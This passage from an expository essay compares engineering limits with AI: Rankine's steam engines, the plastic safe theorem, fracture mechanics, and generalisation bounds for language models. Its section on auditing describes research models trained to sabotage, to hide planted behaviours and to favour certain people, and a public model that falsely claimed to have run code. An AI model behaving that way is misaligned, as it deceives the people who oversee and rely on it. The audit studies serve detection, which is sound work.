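| *Callao*, one boiler | 7.05 | 7.0 | – | 14.2% | 16% |

The errors are all about 1% or less, well within the error of half a pound per square inch that Rankine considered normal for the measuring instrument. But Rankine took the starting pressure, the expansion and the back pressure from ships already in service, so the test covers only the calculation of work from those conditions. The designer of an unbuilt engine would also have had to predict the conditions.

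The efficiencies are calculated too, though the coal figures give them some support. Together, the efficiencies and coal figures imply that the boilers of the *Admiral* and the *Callao* delivered 5.4 and 5.3 million foot-pounds of heat per pound of coal. Both ships had the same ordinary type of boiler, so this is about what we would expect if the efficiencies were right. The check is less certain for the *Thetis*, because fog ended its coal trial after an hour.

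The last two columns show what a limit adds to a design calculation. The steam in the *Admiral* already did more than four fifths of the work that its temperatures allowed, so improving the cylinder could gain little. The *Thetis* did better mainly because its steam entered at about 167 °C instead of 125 °C, which raised the limit itself. Rankine also estimated that the *Admiral*'s furnace and boiler lost nearly half of the coal's heat before it reached the steam, and better cylinders could not reduce that loss.

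### How much the theory changed engines

Carnot advised designers to start with the hottest steam they could manage, let it cool by expanding, and finish with the coldest. Hot steam in a boiler means high pressure, and Carnot noted that engines seldom went above six atmospheres, or about 160 °C. Burning coal exceeds 1,000 °C. An engine working between 1,000 °C and 40 °C could convert at most 75% of its heat into work.

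Engineers had already discovered much of this. Watt's use of expansion, Trevithick's high pressure and Woolf's two-cylinder engine all came before Carnot's book, which explained why they worked. Watt had also invented the steam jacket, a casing of hot steam around the cylinder. Rankine and Clausius each calculated that some steam condenses as it expands and does work, whereas engineers had thought the water in their cylinders came over as liquid from the boiler. The condensed water takes heat from the fresh steam and gives it to the steam about to leave, and a jacket prevents this loss. Engineers could now see that a jacket mattered most when steam expanded from a high pressure to a low one.

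Historians disagree about how much difference the theory made beyond such explanations. Marsden (2004), in *Rankine, (William John) Macquorn (1820–1872)*, describes Rankine's efficiency law of 1851 as a perfect standard for judging real engines. Marsden also reports that contemporaries welcomed Rankine's 1859 manual, *The Steam Engine and Other Prime Movers*, as the first systematic treatise on thermodynamics. Rankine also worked closely with the Glasgow firms that built the *Admiral* and its engines. That is good evidence that the theory reached some leading designers.

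There is also evidence that thermodynamics misled some engineers and did not influence others. Rankine and the shipbuilder James Robert Napier worked on a hot-air engine from 1853 to 1857, because air can be heated far more than steam without dangerous pressure. The engine had the potential that the theory predicted, but they could not overcome the practical problems. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) describes engineers who half understood the theory and thought that boiling water wasted heat. They built engines that ran on ether, alcohol or ammonia, although Carnot had shown that changing the fluid can't raise the limit on efficiency. The *Thetis*, the most efficient of Rankine's ships, used a type of engine and boiler that a Mr Craddock had invented some years earlier.

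Meade (2015), in *Rankine's Manuals and the Disciplining of 'Engineering Science' in Nineteenth-century Britain*, argues that the manuals became standard works because Rankine used them to establish engineering as a university subject in Glasgow, not because of their quality. Each ran to more than 500 pages, and even admirers found them difficult. This weakens the case for using their sales as a measure of influence, but a difficult book can still shape designs if a few important designers use it. At first, thermodynamics probably helped engineers judge engines more than it helped them invent new ones. A clear case of invention came in the 1890s, when Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that followed Carnot's cycle as closely as possible, though he had to depart from the cycle to make the engine work.

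### The entropy of text

Language models also have a limit that does not depend on their design. Suppose a certain passage continues with "yes" 80% of the time and with "no" 20% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609, or 0.50. An overconfident model that gives "yes" 90% has a loss of 0.54, and a model that gives each word 50% has a loss of 0.69. In general,

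average loss = entropy of the text + penalty for wrong probabilities

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is. The penalty is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. No architecture or training method can bring the loss below the entropy, just as no working fluid can get an engine past Carnot's limit. The constant E in the Chinchilla formula is an estimate of this entropy.

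The floor applies only to new text, since a model that has memorised a passage can predict it perfectly. It also depends on the model's input, so giving the model a document that contains the answer lowers the floor, much as a hotter boiler raises the limit on an engine's efficiency.

An engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two thermometer readings, but nobody can measure the entropy of text directly. Most long passages occur only once, so researchers can't count how often each continuation follows. A model's loss on new text gives an upper bound on the entropy, which could be much lower. Researchers therefore estimate the entropy by extrapolation, and the two published fits put Chinchilla's loss about 0.25 and about 0.15 above it. Rankine could tell a shipbuilder how much an engine could still improve, but AI developers can't yet do the same for a model's loss.

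### A floor on error is not a ceiling on harm

Even an exact value for the entropy would not show that a model was safe. Carnot's formula does not predict whether a boiler will burst, and raising the pressure to gain the efficiency it predicts made bursting more dangerous, so engineers needed separate boiler codes. Carnot wrote that safety and durability must often come before saving fuel.

In a language model, low error and good behaviour can conflict. Suppose that in the training text, 30% of requests for a dangerous recipe are followed by the recipe. A model with the lowest possible loss must then give the recipe a probability of 30% after such a request. When developers later train the model to refuse, they deliberately raise its loss on those passages above the minimum.

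A guarantee against harm would instead need an upper limit on the probability that the model does a specified thing. A few such limits are as general as Carnot's. If someone chooses a 20-digit key at random and the model has no information about it, the model's chance of guessing the key in one try is 1 in 10²⁰, whatever its architecture or training. That limit depends on the model lacking information it needs. A capable model already has the information it needs to lie or to help a poisoner, so the same argument doesn't limit the probability of either.

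## Proving safety without knowing the exact state: the safe theorem and generalisation bounds

Carnot's limit holds for every heat engine, whatever goes on inside it. In the mid-twentieth century, structural engineers found a similarly general result that let them prove a steel frame would stand even if they didn't know the forces inside it. The nearest counterpart for neural networks is a generalisation bound, an upper limit on a model's average error on data it has not seen.

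### Why nobody knows the forces in a real frame

Heyman (2018), in *The Structural Engineer's View of Ancient Buildings*, uses a table to illustrate the problem. If the table has three legs, the weight on top and its position determine the force in each leg. A fourth leg adds an unknown force but no new equilibrium equation, so the engineer has to make assumptions about how the legs and floor deform before a computer can calculate all four forces. But if one leg of the real table is a fraction of a millimetre off the ground, the force in that leg is zero, and a slight push may lift a different leg instead.

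Steel frames have the same problem. Builders never set the foundations at exactly the specified level, and the ground settles afterwards. Girders may be slightly too long, and joints give a little. Steel also contains residual stresses, left when parts of it cool at different rates after rolling or welding.

Small errors can matter a great deal. For a 6-metre beam whose ends cannot turn, under an even load of 20 kilonewtons (about two tonnes) per metre, elastic theory gives a bending moment of 60 kilonewton-metres (kNm) at each end. If the beam is a typical steel section 250 mm deep and one end sinks by 10 mm, the calculated moments become 70 kNm at one end and 50 kNm at the other.

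In 1929 British engineers set up the Steel Structures Research Committee because they thought the design rules wasted steel. The committee measured strains in real buildings with a German gauge that compared the pitch of a wire fixed to the structure with that of a wire in the instrument. Brown's *More from the history of steel design code development* quotes the engineer John Baker's verdict that the usual design method was "almost entirely irrational and therefore incapable of refinement". Designers treated the joint between a beam and a column as a free hinge when they sized the beam. They then counted on the joint's stiffness to stop the column from bowing, but ignored that stiffness again when they calculated the bending in the column.

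The committee proposed more realistic rules in 1936, but they were complicated and did not reliably save steel. The 1948 British standard left them out. Baker (1949) concluded that the elastic behaviour of such frames was too complicated to be the basis of a simple rational method. Baker's group had already begun to study the load at which a frame collapses, which turned out to be much easier to calculate.

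### The safe theorem

When the bending moment in a steel beam gets high enough, the whole cross-section yields. The beam then turns at that point like a stiff hinge. The hinge keeps resisting with the same moment, called its moment capacity, and other parts of the beam have to resist any further load. A beam with rigid ends collapses only when it has three such hinges, one at each end and one in the middle.

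Under the safe theorem of plastic theory, any ductile structure will stand if an engineer can find some set of internal forces that balances the loads and nowhere exceeds yield. The actual forces may be quite different.

For the 6-metre beam, balance requires the moment at mid-span plus the average moment at the ends to equal load per metre × length² ÷ 8, which is 90 kNm. The engineer can divide this 90 kNm between mid-span and the ends in any way.

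| Assumed state | Moment at each end (kNm) | Moment at mid-span (kNm) | Capacity needed (kNm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic collapse | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Elastic, ends perfectly rigid | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Simply supported (ends free to turn) | 0 | 90 | 90 |

A beam with a moment capacity of either 60 or 90 kNm is safe, even though neither calculation describes the real beam exactly. If one end sinks by 10 mm, a beam with a capacity of 60 kNm may yield at the other end, but the rest of the beam can carry the moment that the yielded end cannot.

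The proof compares the work done by the load with the work needed to turn the hinges. Suppose the beam has a capacity of 50 kNm and starts to collapse:

1. Each half of the beam turns by a small angle θ. The end hinges turn by θ each and the middle one by 2θ, or 4θ in total.
2. The load of 120 kilonewtons sinks by 1.5θ metres on average, so it does 180θ of work.
3. Turning the hinges takes 50 × 4θ, or 200θ. The load can't supply this much, so the beam doesn't collapse.

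The same argument works for other structures and other patterns of hinges. For any set of moments that balances the load, the moments multiplied by the hinge rotations in a small movement equal the load's work, as 45 × 4θ does here. If those moments are below capacity everywhere, turning the hinges takes more work than the load can do. Settlement and residual stress do not appear in the calculation, so they don't change the collapse load as long as they barely change the structure's shape.

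An engineer can also guess a pattern of hinges and calculate the load that would cause it, which gives an upper bound on the true collapse load. For the beam, both methods give a required capacity of 45 kNm, so this value is exact.

The theorem also helps explain why the rules Baker despised rarely led to disaster. Brown notes that experience since 1948 suggests the rules are safe but conservative. Heyman points out that design codes wrongly imply that a structure has one calculable state, but the calculations they require still produce a set of forces under which the structure can stand.

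### Where the theorem fails

The material has to be ductile. Suppose the beam is brittle and has a moment capacity of 45 kNm. At a load of 15 kN/m, the elastic moment at the ends reaches 45 kNm and they crack. The ends then carry no moment, so the moment at mid-span rises to 67.5 kNm and the beam breaks at three quarters of the load it could have carried if it were ductile.

The proof also assumes that the structure keeps its shape until the hinges form, so no part may buckle before then. A slender column can buckle well before it yields. The joints must be able to turn without losing strength.

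In 1966 Heyman extended the safe theorem to masonry, even though stone is brittle. He could do this because a joint between stones can open like a hinge and still carry compression at its edge. For masonry, the engineer has to find a line of thrust that lies inside the stone, instead of a set of balanced forces below yield. When a cathedral rebuilds a flying buttress, the sloping arch that props up a high vault from outside, the engineer can't calculate the vault's actual thrust, but can calculate limits on it and design temporary props accordingly.

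The extension has exceptions that engineers took decades to notice. Bagi's *When Heyman's Safe Theorem of Rigid Block Systems Fails* describes simple arrangements of blocks that collapse even though a set of forces exists that would balance the loads. In one, a roof block tips over when the load on its overhanging side becomes too great. The balancing forces rely on friction, which Heyman's assumptions make unlimited. Bagi shows that the theorem holds only for movements in which neighbouring stones do not shift along their joints. The danger is obvious in this example, but a computer program based on the theorem could miss a similar fault deep inside a complicated building.

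### A bound on error

Developers cannot calculate how a large network will respond to every future input. They can measure its error on the training data, but a low error may only mean that it has memorised them. The compression bound limits how misleading the training error can be. Suppose a developer can describe the model in C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, and trains it on n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − d,

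error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/d)) ÷ (2n))

Here "error" means the fraction of wrong answers. The formula comes from three steps:

1. Take one model chosen before anyone looks at the data. The chance that its error on the n examples is at least g below its true error is at most e^(−2ng²).
2. Training chooses a model after looking at the data, so it may pick one that was merely lucky on those examples. But C bits can describe at most 2^C models, so the chance that any of them was this lucky is at most 2^C × e^(−2ng²).
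3. Setting this chance equal to d and solving for g gives the square root.

The argument covers all the models at once, so the developer may use any training method, just as an engineer may choose any set of balanced forces. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family of bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct"), in which the developer gives every possible model a weight before seeing the data. The penalty is larger if training ends at a model with a low weight. The compression bound gives higher weights to models with shorter descriptions.

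Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply such bounds to judges, which are language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They adapt an existing judge to new examples. Only the adaptation counts towards C, because the original judge existed before the data. Their most compact method can train one number for each of a judge's 32 layers and store each number in 2 bits. A shared scale takes another 16 bits, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits.

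For 300,567 examples and 95% confidence, the simple formula gives:

- **80 bits:** √((55.5 + 3.0) ÷ 601,134) = 0.01. A judge that is wrong on 15% of the training examples will be wrong on at most 16% of new ones.
- **800,000 bits:** √((554,518 + 3) ÷ 601,134) = 0.96. With the same training error, the limit is 111%, which every model satisfies.

Researchers call the second bound vacuous. It is realistic, since adaptations made with LoRA, a standard method, took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. On this dataset, Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula to certify upper bounds of 17% to 23% on the error rates of five compactly adapted judges. The compact judges' error rates on test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges, so the guarantee required giving up some accuracy.

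A developer with enough labelled data can get a guarantee more easily by testing the finished model on new examples. The test data are not used to choose the model, so C drops out of the formula, and 10,000 examples give a margin of 1.2 percentage points regardless of the model's size. Compression bounds are more useful when labelled examples are too scarce to set some aside, or when the aim is to explain why a model generalises.

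### Bounds for language models

Older bounds grew with the number of parameters and were vacuous for large networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters, but this required compressing the models so severely that they wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This made the sample far larger and extended the bounds to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

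A non-vacuous bound only has to beat random guessing, so it can still be far above the measured loss. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for the small model GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 and was vacuous. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports a tighter bound of about 3.8 for a model with a training loss of about 2, where random guessing would give about 11.

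*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi et al., 2026) gives the best generalisation bounds for billion-parameter language models. In its method, a student model generates possible training texts, and a teacher model picks which ones the student learns from. Anyone who knows the picks can repeat the training, so the picks are a complete description of the student. They take up about 1 bit per parameter, against 4 for the previous best method. Larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss, which helps explain why adding parameters does not make them generalise worse. The guarantee applies to the student, so a developer who wants one for an existing model has to train a student to imitate it.

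All of these token-level bounds limit the error only for next tokens redrawn after the same passages of training text, which is a weaker guarantee than one for new documents. Finzi and colleagues add that the quality of the text a model writes may matter more than its loss on natural text.

Bounds on task performance avoid that problem. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks whose answers a program can check: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher without tight limits on its size, then a highly compressible student to imitate it. The student's guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

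### An average is not a load

If its conditions hold, the safe theorem guarantees that the beam will stand every time it carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. A generalisation bound covers only the average error over many inputs, which rare failures barely change, just as they barely change the average loss. If one response in 1,000 contains instructions for making a poison, a judge that misses every one could still satisfy a certificate that its error rate is at most 17%.

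Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs on which a model fails. Lamb and colleagues allow the data to include attacks, but later inputs must come from the same distribution as the data the certificate is based on. The certificate no longer holds if the developer changes the monitored model or its instructions, or if users start to ask different things. An engineer also has to recheck a floor if its use changes, but can usually work out whether the new load is lighter or heavier, and prompts have no comparable scale.

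The safe theorem works for every specified load because an engineer can check the forces against the strength of the material at each point. Nobody knows of a similar check for a large language model that would rule out deception or harmful advice on every input in a given class. Formal verification aims to provide such proofs, but they are much harder to get than a bound on average error.

### Accuracy or certainty

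Learning mechanics favours average-case predictions over worst-case bounds, which are much less accurate. The two published versions of the Chinchilla formula predict losses for Chinchilla within 2% of each other, whereas the upper bound on loss in Finzi's example is almost twice the training loss. A bound that loose would be little help to a developer choosing between two training runs. An average-case prediction is also easier to refute, because a network that does much better than predicted is evidence against the theory but is consistent with an upper bound.

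An average-case prediction can be wrong in either direction, while a worst-case bound whose assumptions hold can err only by being too cautious. Structural engineers use both. They use elastic theory to predict how far a floor will sag in ordinary use, where a moderate error is a nuisance, and can use plastic theory to show that the floor won't collapse. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. To do that, it would have to predict how often rare failures occur, or help researchers prove that some of them cannot happen.

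## Cracks: designing with flaws that cannot be removed

Estimates of the attraction between molecules suggest that glass should withstand a pull of about a million psi. A. A. Griffith, an engineer at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, tested some glass around 1920 and found that it broke at 24,900 psi. Common metals break at between a twentieth and a hundredth of their theoretical strength. Glass is weaker than its theoretical strength mainly because it contains tiny cracks. Cracks also explain why metal parts can break under loads that seem safe.

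### Railway axles and repeated loads

Railway engineers faced this problem long before anyone could explain it. In 1842 a locomotive axle broke near Versailles, killing over 50 people according to Siemens' *History of fatigue*. Many people thought that use slowly turned tough, fibrous iron into brittle crystals. In *Why Things Break*, Petroski (2007) says the young Rankine questioned this in 1843, since the iron might have been crystalline when new. Rankine advised makers to change an axle's diameter gradually rather than abruptly. The advice was sound because stress concentrates at sharp corners, but the crystal theory lasted for the rest of the century.

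After a railway bridge over the River Dee collapsed in 1847, a royal commission tested full-size iron girders and confirmed that repeated loading weakens them, an effect engineers came to call fatigue. The German engineer August Wöhler measured it with a machine that rotated a loaded axle, so that each turn stretched and then squeezed every point on its surface. Plotting the stress against the number of turns before the axle broke gave a curve that engineers could use to predict how long an axle would last at a given stress.

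Metal can fail in this way at a stress well below what would permanently deform it in a single pull. According to WMT&R's *History of Fatigue Testing*, Wöhler concluded in 1870 that the range of the stress matters more than its peak. He also introduced the idea of an endurance limit, a stress below which a part seems to last indefinitely. Wöhler's curves are empirical laws for parts like the ones he tested. An engineer can't use them to judge an axle that already has a crack of a certain length.

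### Griffith's energy argument

Griffith began with a puzzle about scratches. Elastic theory implied that a scratch multiplies the stress around it by between two and six, depending on its shape but not its size. A scratch one ten-thousandth of an inch deep should therefore weaken a one-inch shaft as much as a groove a hundred times as deep. In practice, small scratches did less harm than large ones, so the highest stress could not by itself determine when a part breaks. Griffith (1920), in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, considered energy instead:

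1. A stretched plate stores energy, like a stretched spring. A crack lets the material around it relax, which releases some of that energy.
2. A crack twice as long relaxes a region twice as long and twice as wide, so it releases four times as much energy.
3. Creating the crack's two new surfaces takes energy, because the molecules attract one another. A crack twice as long takes only twice as much.
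4. Lengthening a short crack therefore takes more energy than it releases, and the crack stays as it is. Beyond a critical length the balance reverses, and the crack runs through the plate with no increase in load.

In its modern form, the result for a thin plate is

breaking stress = √(2 × E × T ÷ (π × a))

where E is the stiffness, T is the energy needed per unit area of new surface, and a is half the length of the crack. Breaking stress × √a should then be the same for every crack in a given material. Griffith cracked some glass bulbs, heated them to relieve their internal stresses, and burst them with pressure.

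| Length of crack (inches) | Breaking stress (psi) | Breaking stress × √a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 864 | 237 |
| 0.27 | 623 | 228 |
| 0.54 | 482 | 251 |
| 0.89 | 366 | 244 |

Six tests on glass tubes gave similar values, and the average of all ten was 239. Griffith had predicted 266 from the stiffness and surface tension of the glass, but the close agreement was partly luck, because the original formula contained a mistaken factor that Griffith later corrected. The modern formula gives about 133 from the same measurements, so breaking the glass must have taken about three times as much energy as Griffith estimated. The nearly constant last column is better evidence for the theory because it doesn't depend on that estimate.

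Griffith also calculated flaw size from strength. Apparently sound glass that broke at 24,900 psi had to contain flaws about 0.0002 inches (0.005 mm) long. Very thin fibres have no room for large flaws, so they should be stronger, and a fibre 0.00013 inches thick did reach 491,000 psi. Knott (2015), in *Phenomena of rupture and flow in solids*, traces all later attempts to calculate the fracture strength of real materials to Griffith's paper.

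### Welded ships and the Comet

The formula did not work for steel, because the metal around a crack stretches permanently and absorbs far more energy than is needed to create the new surfaces. Few engineers used it before the Second World War, when American shipyards began to weld ships instead of riveting them. *Liberty ships and welded merchant vessel failures (WWII)* quotes a lecture that gives the official investigation's figures. Of 4,694 welded merchant ships, including the mass-produced Liberty cargo ships, 970 suffered fractures. The hull broke completely in 24 and the bottom in one more. Eight ships were lost, and 26 people died.

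The tanker *Schenectady* split almost in two at its dock in 1943, in still conditions at an air temperature of −5 °C. Steel that stretches in an ordinary test can snap when it is cold and has a crack or sharp notch. Poor welds and hatch corners acted as notches. Welding also made the hull one continuous piece of metal, so a crack could run from plate to plate, whereas a riveted joint often stopped it.

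Regulators made shipbuilders fit crack arrestors, which interrupt the continuous plating, but these did not prevent every failure. The Mariners' Museum records that the tankers *Pendleton* and *Fort Mercer* each had the four required arrestors when they broke apart in 1952, killing 13 people in all.

The Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled service, showed how badly a test on one good specimen can mislead. In January 1954 one broke up near Elba after 1,286 pressurised flights, and in April another broke up near Naples after 903, although a test fuselage had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles. Investigators then tested a retired Comet in a water tank, and it failed after 3,057 cycles, when cracks spread rapidly from a hatch window.

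*Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) attributes the wide range of lifetimes to manufacturing flaws. The Comet lost near Elba had left the factory with a crack near a window, and workers had drilled a hole at the crack's end to stop it growing. Another likely reason for the range is that the makers had first loaded the test fuselage well above its working pressure, which can slow later cracking.

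### Irwin's critical crack

In the 1950s George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory adapted Griffith's idea to metals. Instead of calculating the energy of new surfaces, Irwin measured all the energy that a growing crack absorbs, including the energy that permanently stretches the metal at its tip. Irwin also showed that the stresses near the tip of any sharp crack that is being pulled open have the same pattern and differ only in intensity. For a crack of half-length a through a wide plate, that intensity is

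K = stress × √(π × a)

The crack runs when K reaches the material's fracture toughness, which a laboratory measures by breaking a specimen with a crack of known length. Suppose the toughness is 50 MPa√m (megapascals times the square root of a metre) and the stress is 200 MPa:

- **Toughness of 50:** critical half-length = (50 ÷ 200)² ÷ π = 0.020 m, or 20 mm.
- **Toughness of 25:** critical half-length = (25 ÷ 200)² ÷ π = 0.005 m, or 5 mm.

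Halving the toughness cuts the critical crack length to a quarter, and so does doubling the stress. A stronger alloy can therefore make a structure less safe if the designer uses its strength to justify a higher stress.

An engineer can now use a property measured on one part to calculate when a different, cracked part will break, as Navier did for uncracked beams. The formula needs a correction for other shapes, and it holds only if the permanently stretched zone at the crack's tip is small compared with the crack and the part.

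### How fast a crack grows

A crack shorter than the critical length can still grow a little with each load. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris and colleagues found that the growth follows a simple empirical law:

growth per cycle = C × (range of K)ᵐ

The range of K is the difference between its highest and lowest values in a cycle, and C and m come from tests on the material. For many steels m is about 3, so doubling the range of stress makes a crack grow eight times as fast.

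Suppose the stress on the tougher plate rises from 0 to 200 MPa and falls back to 0 in every cycle, with m = 3 and C = 10⁻¹¹ (lengths in metres and K in MPa√m). A crack with a half-length of 1 mm then grows by about 0.000014 mm per cycle. Adding up the growth over successive cycles gives the number of cycles left before the half-length reaches 20 mm.

| Starting half-length | Cycles until the plate breaks |
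|---|---|
| 1 mm | 110,000 |
| 2 mm | 69,000 |
| 5 mm | 32,000 |
| 10 mm | 13,000 |

Most of the plate's life passes while the crack is small and hard to find. Very short cracks and cracks close to the critical length can grow faster than the Paris law predicts.

### Damage tolerance

The US Air Force began a programme of fatigue tests after several B-47 bombers broke up in 1958. Such tests show how long a normal airframe lasts, but on 22 December 1969 an F-111 lost a wing after only 105 hours of flight, killing both crew members. AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF* traces the failure to a forging flaw in a steel wing fitting, which factory inspectors had missed because it lay close to a reinforcing rib.

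An advisory board recommended that the Air Force design all future aircraft to tolerate damage, and standards issued in 1972 and 1974 put this into effect. For a part that would bring down the aircraft if it broke, the method is as follows:

1. Assume that the part already has a crack in the worst place, as large as an inspection could miss.
2. Calculate the critical size from the toughness and the highest expected stress.
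3. Calculate how many flights the crack would need to grow from the assumed size to the critical size.
4. Inspect the part well before then, often at half that interval.

If inspectors of the steel plate might miss a crack with a half-length of 2 mm, they have 69,000 cycles to find it, so they could inspect every 34,000 cycles. If they might miss a crack with a half-length of 5 mm, they would have to inspect every 16,000 cycles.

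The Air Force also ruled out large flaws without seeing them, by loading each F-111 while it was cold, when the steel is less tough. If cold halves the toughness of the plate in the example, a plate that survives 200 MPa while cold can't have a crack with a half-length above 5 mm. It would have at least 32,000 cycles left at normal temperature.

This guarantee depends on the inspections and on the actual loads matching the expected ones. Lincoln describes an F-4 that crashed in 1973 although its structure was supposed to survive the failure of any one member. The backup member protected the aircraft only briefly, because no inspection was designed to find the broken one. In another case, the Air Force changed how it used its T-38 trainers without telling the engineers who set the inspection intervals. Tiffany and colleagues cite an analysis of the 37 aircraft the Air Force had lost to structural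 failures since 1972, in which fatigue still accounted for 44%.

### Inspecting models for planted flaws

Damage tolerance requires a measurable flaw size, a critical value for that size, a law for how flaws grow, and an inspection method of known sensitivity. Of these four, the inspection method is the most developed for unwanted behaviour in trained models. Aircraft engineers measure how sensitive an inspection method is by giving inspectors parts with known cracks, and AI researchers now similarly give auditors models with planted behaviours.

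In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI auditor had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a larger set of 56 models that they had trained not to confess. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues mixed two harmless models with three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work.

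| Audit | Planted behaviours found |
|---|---|
| *AuditBench*, AI auditor that could only chat with the model | 35.5% |
| *AuditBench*, AI auditor with the best extra tool | 58.0% |
| *AuditBench*, easiest group of models, average over tools | 51.3% |
| *AuditBench*, hardest group of models, average over tools | 22.2% |
| Saboteurs, AI auditor alone | 1 of 3 |
| Saboteurs, AI auditor and human | 3 of 3 |

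The human auditor raised no false alarm about the two harmless models. But catching all three saboteurs is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. The *AuditBench* auditor was a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better, but it needed only one correct guess in ten to succeed. The easiest and hardest groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them, and nobody knows which group is more like a model that has gone wrong by accident.

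Repeating an audit may not help much, because a second run is likely to miss the same behaviours as the first. If misses were independent, two audits that each find 58% of behaviours would together miss only 18%. But detection varied widely by behaviour. The chat-only auditor found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely found a bias towards giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

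*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that can find behaviours ordinary questioning misses. The test retrains a small part of a model and measures how readily the model picks up a suspected behaviour. It separated five models with planted behaviours from matching models without them, which ten kinds of attack had failed to do. It also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted. One public model, already known to claim falsely that it had run code, scored 0.64 for that behaviour and 0.00 for two others that an extensive search had not found in it. The auditor has to suspect a behaviour to test for it, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not compared the test with other methods in a realistic audit.

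That score is one possible measure of a flaw's size. Another is the share of test scenarios in which the behaviour appears, which Sheshadri and colleagues measured. Unlike the length of a crack, which is the same whatever load the aircraft carries, this share depends on the scenarios chosen. For example, it would be zero for the model that favours Anthropic researchers if no scenario included one.

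Neither study identifies a critical value of its measure at which serious harm follows. That value would have to differ between behaviours, because a model could do less harm by flattering thousands of users than by a single act of sabotage.

Growth is simpler in one respect, because the parameters of a released model normally stay fixed. Every copy also has the same flaws, so a developer can inspect one copy thoroughly instead of inspecting each one. But behaviour can change with further training, new tools or a longer conversation. Kane and colleagues studied one model that expresses apparent distress only after several exchanges. To set an inspection interval, a developer would need to know how much of each kind of change a model can undergo before a harmless tendency becomes dangerous, and none of these audits measured that.

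## From processing to structure to properties: designing alloys and training models

An engineer who knows a steel's toughness can calculate how large a crack it will survive, but that number does not help a steelmaker produce a tougher steel. For centuries steelmakers relied on recipes for heating, hammering and cooling. Metallurgists began to replace the recipes with design once they understood that processing determines a metal's internal structure, which in turn determines properties such as strength. AI developers can choose how to train a model and test how it behaves, and researchers are now studying the internal structure that connects training to behavior.

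### What the microscope and the phase rule explained

If a smith heats a steel bar containing 0.8% carbon to 850 °C and cools it slowly, the steel becomes soft enough to file. If the smith plunges the hot bar into water instead, the steel becomes hard enough to scratch glass but shatters easily. Chemical analysis can't explain the difference, because the steel has the same composition in both cases.

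In 1863 Henry Clifton Sorby, a scientist in Sheffield, began polishing pieces of iron and steel, etching them with acid and looking at them under a microscope. He saw that the metal consisted of small crystals, called grains. Slowly cooled steel also contains alternating thin layers of almost pure iron and hard iron carbide. In quenched steel the carbon has no time to separate out and instead distorts the crystal into a hard, brittle form called martensite. Few metallurgists took up Sorby's method before the 1880s.

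In 1876 the American physicist Willard Gibbs published a rule about which structures can exist together. A phase is a part of the material with its own composition and atomic arrangement, such as the iron carbide. At fixed pressure,

degrees of freedom = number of elements − number of phases + 1

The degrees of freedom are the quantities, such as temperature, that can change without a phase disappearing. Iron and carbon with three phases have 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 degrees of freedom, so those three phases can coexist at only one temperature. The rule does not give that temperature, which is known from measurement to be 727 °C. In 1900 the Dutch chemist Bakhuis Roozeboom used the rule to correct the iron-carbon phase diagram, which maps the phases present at each temperature and composition.

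A metallurgist can calculate structure from such a map. Just above 727 °C, a steel with 0.4% carbon consists of nearly pure iron (0.02% carbon) and a second phase with 0.77% carbon. For the average carbon content to be 0.4%, the second phase must make up (0.40 − 0.02) ÷ (0.77 − 0.02), or 51%, of the steel. With further slow cooling, this phase turns into the layered structure, so about half of the finished steel is layered.

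The map applies only if the steel cools slowly enough to reach equilibrium, so martensite does not appear on it. Metallurgists had to measure separately how long each change takes, and Edmund Davenport and Edgar Bain published the first charts of these times in 1930.

### Dislocations and grain size

Metals were also far softer than theory predicted. In 1926 the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel calculated the stress needed to slide one sheet of atoms over another all at once. The calculated stress for copper is roughly 7,600 MPa, but a soft crystal of pure copper starts to deform permanently at about 1 MPa.

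Geoffrey Taylor, Egon Orowan and Michael Polanyi independently explained the gap in 1934. Real crystals contain dislocations, places where a sheet of atoms ends partway through the crystal. A dislocation can move by breaking one row of bonds at a time, as someone can move a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it. Dislocations make metals easy to bend, just as cracks make glass easy to break. Researchers first watched dislocations move under an electron microscope in 1956.

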